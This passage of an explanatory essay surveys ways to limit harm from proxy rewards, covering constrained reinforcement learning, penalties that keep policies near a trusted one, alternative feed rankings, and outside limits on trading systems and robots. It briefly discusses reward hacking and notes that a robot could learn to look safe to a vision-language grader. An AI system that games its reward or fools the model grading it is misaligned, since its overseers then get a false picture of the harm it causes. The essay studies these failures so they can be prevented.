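where J_R is the policy's average total reward, J_C is its average total cost (for example, its number of crashes) and d is the budget. The usual method subtracts λ × cost from the reward and adjusts the multiplier λ as training goes on. A simple rule for doing this is

new λ = old λ + η × (J_C − d), but never below zero

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The multiplier rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), many practical algorithms work this way, with a separate multiplier for each constraint.

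The delivery robot from an earlier section had a short route worth 0.636, with a 5 percent chance of a crash, and a safe long route worth 0.547. If the owner accepts one crash in 100 trips, d is 0.01, and in this example η is 10. At first λ is 0 and the robot takes the short route. Its crash rate is 0.04 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.4 a round. The long route scores higher once λ reaches about 1.8, so the robot switches to it after five rounds, when λ is 2.0. The crash rate is now 0.01 under the limit, so λ falls by 0.1 a round until it reaches 1.7, when the robot takes the short route again. From then on it takes the short route in one round out of five, which averages exactly one crash per 100 trips.

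The owner never had to decide how large the penalty for a crash should be. If the short route's crash risk fell to 1 percent and the owner tightened the limit to one crash per 1,000 trips, λ would automatically rise to about 11.5.

But a robot that gains reward by taking risks will cause as much harm as its budget allows. An engineer who stopped training in the wrong round would deploy a robot that crashes on 5 percent of its trips. Another problem, which *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, is that an agent can break a safety limit at particular steps while its total for the whole run stays within budget.

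Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, wrote down safety requirements for the vision-language-action models that control robots, deliberately provoked unsafe behaviour, and then trained the models under constraints. Each kind of safety cost had its own budget, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). On tasks in which a robot moves around and handles objects, *SafeVLA* cut the cost of safety violations by 83.58 percent, leaving about a sixth. This didn't reduce task performance, which rose by 3.85 percent.

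*ShieldVLA* (2026) attributes such leftovers to penalizing average cost, which it says can also make robots too cautious. It instead trains a second network to estimate which situations the robot can still get out of safely. The robot pursues reward inside that region and concentrates on recovery near its edge. Across five sets of navigation and handling tasks, this cut the safety cost by 57 percent on average compared with *SafeVLA* and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points.

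However, *ShieldVLA* gets its safety scores from a vision-language model that grades images against a rubric, so its measure of harm is also a proxy, and a robot could learn to look safe to the grader. Laidlaw and colleagues object more generally that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to designing the constraints. That seems right for harms nobody thought of, since a limit on collisions won't stop a robot from scratching the floor. For harms that people can name, it is still easier to agree on an acceptable rate than on how many deliveries would offset a broken wrist.

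Learning a constraint also requires examples of breaking it. *SafeDojo* (2026) lists unsafe exploration among the drawbacks of the standard methods, and has the robot practise in a model that predicts video of the results of its actions. The penalty for a collision in training then depends on how well the model predicts collisions.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Some designers can't list what the reward omits but do have a policy that behaves acceptably. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that such a policy can protect them. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the trusted policy. For any new policy that does only things the trusted one sometimes does,

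gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the trusted policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. The last term, χ² (chi-squared), measures how much the two policies differ in the share of time they spend on each combination of situation and action. It is calculated by squaring the new policy's share for each combination, dividing by the trusted policy's share, adding up the results and subtracting 1.

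Suppose ordinary drivers spend 1 percent of their time stopped on a ramp, and r is 0.6. A policy that stops there 2 percent of the time, and otherwise drives as they do, has a χ² of about 0.01. It is sure to improve the true reward if it raises the proxy by more than 0.08 standard deviations. A policy that stops there half the time has a χ² of about 24 and would have to raise the proxy by more than 3.9 standard deviations for the same assurance. The required gain is much larger for unusual behaviour because the proxy's record provides little evidence about it.

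Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of √χ² from the proxy during training. Developers of language models already subtract a similar penalty, but theirs compares individual actions and uses KL divergence, which rises more slowly for very unusual behaviour. In tasks with many steps, small differences between actions can add up. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time looks almost normal at every step, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range.

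The table gives the true reward in the five tasks, where higher is better. Each penalty column uses the strength that worked best.

| Task | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on time spent | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
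| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Toy gardening | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The χ² penalty prevented reward hacking in all five tasks, but it also limited how much the policies improved. In the traffic and insulin tasks, training with the penalty achieved about 85 percent of the improvement that training on the true reward did. In the pandemic task it achieved 11 percent, perhaps because good pandemic policies look very different from the trusted one.

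Choosing the penalty's strength is harder outside the laboratory, because Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best value by looking at the true reward, which a real designer doesn't have. A penalty that is too weak fails, as Meta found when its ad-writing model drifted into repetitive text despite having one.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* takes the same idea further. It assumes that the true reward could be any reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy, and trains the policy to do as well as possible against the worst of them:

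maximise over policies π [minimum over plausible rewards R of J(π, R)]

The inner minimum has an exact formula, so the algorithm doesn't have to search through the rewards. In the insulin task, with r set to 0.9, the worst plausible result was 1.7 standard deviations below the trusted policy's, compared with 255 for Laidlaw and colleagues' method. On the true reward, however, the new method did worse than theirs in three of the five tasks (traffic, gardening and the language model) and better in two. This trade-off is expected, because the policy gives up some reward in the likely case to avoid a disaster in an unlikely one.

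If r is wrong, the method may fail to improve on the trusted policy. In the traffic task, only two of the nine values of r tested produced a policy better than the trusted one, while the older method beat the trusted policy at seven of the nine matching settings. The paper's rule is to choose the r with the best worst case, and this picked one of the two good values without using the true reward. The paper also suggests estimating r by measuring the true reward on a sample. For example, a company could ask users to rate some of the posts in a newest-first feed and check how well the ratings match its engagement score.

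Cautious remedies sometimes gain very little. Wong and Campajola also froze their game's known solution, halved the cost of trading, and let an agent learn only an adjustment to the frozen policy. The agent reliably improved on that policy but closed only 2.22 percent of the gap to the new best strategy.

### Changing the signal

A feed's owner can also replace the quantity it ranks by. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran the first experiment to compare several alternative rankings directly on several platforms. They altered what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 presidential election. Participants installed a browser extension that sent each feed's top 30 to 50 posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts. About 2,700 people kept the ordinary ranking, and the rest got one of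 five alternatives:

- One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- One did the same and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- One replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- One replaced them with political posts that a language model expected people in both parties to value.
- One added news from 95 credible outlets, matched to the person's interests.

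Together, the five feeds reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. If you picked one person from the altered feeds and one from the ordinary feed at random, the first would be less polarised about 50.8 times in 100. On the 100-point scale of warmth towards each party, the gap between people's own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues estimate that this gap has grown by an average of 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so the reduction would undo about two and a half years of growth. The effect is similar to the two points that Piccardi and colleagues found after ten days on X, which suggests that it doesn't wear off while the altered feed continues.

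The evidence is weaker than the study's size suggests. The paper gives the p-value for polarisation only as below 0.05, which is a weak standard when polarisation was one of ten main outcomes. Only two of the five feeds had a significant effect individually: the one that also moved insults down and the one that added news. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

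Active time fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X. Only the X result fits the paper's subtitle, which describes less polarisation "without sacrificing engagement". The losses on the other two platforms are small enough that a company under public pressure might accept them. The new feeds were an improvement by the public's objective, but participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, so changing the signal still leaves open whose objective counts.

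Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking, because it would reach phones as well as desktop computers and people would start writing for it. But writing for the ranking could also weaken the effects. Once a compassion classifier determines whose writing gets read, some writers will learn to score well on it without being more compassionate.

A company could instead let users choose the signal, much as the European Commission wants TikTok to do. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label posts on X by the values they express, such as caring, achievement or pleasure. Users set a weight for each value, and the system ranked their feeds by the weighted total. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users could tell the resulting feed from X's in a blind comparison, though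 less easily when they had adjusted several values at once. Any two posts kept the same relative order about 53 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. This shows that the controls work, but people may recognise a feed as theirs without benefiting from it or continuing to use it.

Asking people what they want has practical limits too. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, note that users often struggle with feed controls. Surveys usually ask about one post at a time, which is tiring and reveals little about other posts. The researchers had 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 build a news feed for an invented person, and the participants considered their feeds better and more satisfying than one built for engagement. But the study included only people who had already shown a gap between what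 they said they wanted and what they engaged with. It is also easier to choose wisely for someone else, and the same participants often engaged with low-quality posts when choosing for themselves.

### Limits outside the learner

The remedies described so far all change what a system learns or the criteria it ranks by. An outside limit blocks certain actions regardless of the policy's output. It can therefore also block actions caused by software faults, which no reward could have prevented.

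In markets, the simplest limit is a check on each order before it goes out. Since 2011, US rules have required brokers to block orders that exceed preset financial limits, and the SEC found that Knight Capital's checks did not meet this requirement when its trading program malfunctioned. US exchanges also halt share trading automatically, normally for 15 minutes after a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 index and for the rest of the day after a 20 percent fall. In the flash crash of 2010, an automatic five-second pause in futures trading came just before prices steadied.

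A cap can make a bad reward much less dangerous. If stakes were capped at 20 percent of its account, the profit-maximising agent that staked everything on a 60 percent bet would stake 20 percent each time, which happens to be the Kelly stake. But the cap doesn't adjust to the odds, so if the chance of winning fell to 55 percent, the agent would still stake 20 percent and its typical account would stop growing.

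Cut-offs have a similar weakness. Suppose the same agent must stop for good once its account is down 25 percent. One loss leaves it with 80 percent of its money and a second leaves it with 64 percent, so the rule takes effect only after a 36 percent loss. The first two bets also have a 16 percent chance of both losing, which would shut down an agent whose bets were good.

Saidd's simulator included both kinds of limit. It replaced any order the account couldn't support with an instruction to hold, and closed all positions if the account fell below a quarter of its starting value. The agent could still hold positions worth up to 30 times its own money, and at that level a 3.3 percent price move against it would wipe it out. A stricter limit on actions had more effect. Saidd compared the usual ten actions, which included adding to winning or losing positions, with a version that allowed only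 three. Under the same reward, the largest drawdown fell from 2.3 percent with ten actions to 0.3 percent with three, and the return fell from 57.1 percent to 33.2 percent. This was again a single run on training data, but the change in drawdown is proportionally as large as any in the table of penalties, and it didn't require tuning weights.

For robots, the obvious limits are on speed and force. The energy of a moving arm rises with the square of its speed, so an arm moving at a quarter of the speed hits with a sixteenth of the energy, but it takes four times as long to do the same movement. Industrial robots commonly move no faster than 250 millimetres a second while someone is programming them by hand. A force limit stops the motors when the arm meets too much resistance, which helps even if the cameras did not detect the person in the way. The same limit may also stop the robot from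 opening a stiff drawer.

More elaborate limits depend on what the robot can perceive. *VLSA* (2025) adds a safety layer to an existing vision-language-action model without retraining it. It argues that safety training alone leaves a robot's behaviour dependent on a model's probabilistic output, with no explicit boundary that holds while the robot is working. That is a good reason to add the layer, but it can't protect an obstacle the system hasn't detected. Fixed rules can also be wrong, as with Uber's one-second delay before braking, which made the crash in Arizona worse.

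### A sleep reminder that raised late-night use

Feeds have outside limits too, such as the 90 hours a month that the New Mexico court set for teenagers on Meta's platforms. Milder interventions are more common, and one shows what can happen when the underlying system keeps learning. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign to reduce late-night viewing on a large short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform showed a randomly chosen group of users a feed that ranked short videos of celebrities encouraging people to rest higher than usual.

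During the campaign week, those users' late-night use rose by 14.75 percent compared with the control group's, and their overall use by 2.18 percent. The increase continued for weeks after the platform stopped promoting the videos.

Luo and colleagues call their explanation forced exploration. Suppose the recommender shows a type of video only if it estimates that the user would watch more than 10 percent of such videos. For celebrity videos it estimates 5 percent, but the true figure is 20 percent. The user never sees one, so the recommender never gets the evidence that would correct its estimate. The campaign then puts 20 celebrity videos in the feed, and the user watches four. The estimate rises, and the recommender keeps showing celebrity videos after the reminders have gone. In the platform's records, later feeds did give more weight to related content.

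The fact that use stayed high after the boost ended is better evidence for this explanation than the 14.75 percent. During the campaign, people may simply have enjoyed the celebrities, which requires no learning by the recommender. After the boost ended, the most likely cause of the continued use is a changed feed, though habit is another possibility. The platform could test this by running the campaign again and excluding half of the users' responses to the reminders from the recommender's training data. If use stayed high only among users whose responses were included, the recommender's learning was responsible, and excluding everyone's responses would let the platform run such campaigns safely.

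Luo and colleagues describe the change as a correction, because the recommender had underestimated what these users liked and now matched their tastes better. That is true in terms of engagement, but viewing figures don't show whether the users were better off. Some may have found videos they were glad to watch at an hour when they would have been awake anyway, while others may have lost sleep they wanted. To tell these groups apart, the platform would have to ask people how they slept and whether they were glad they had stayed up.
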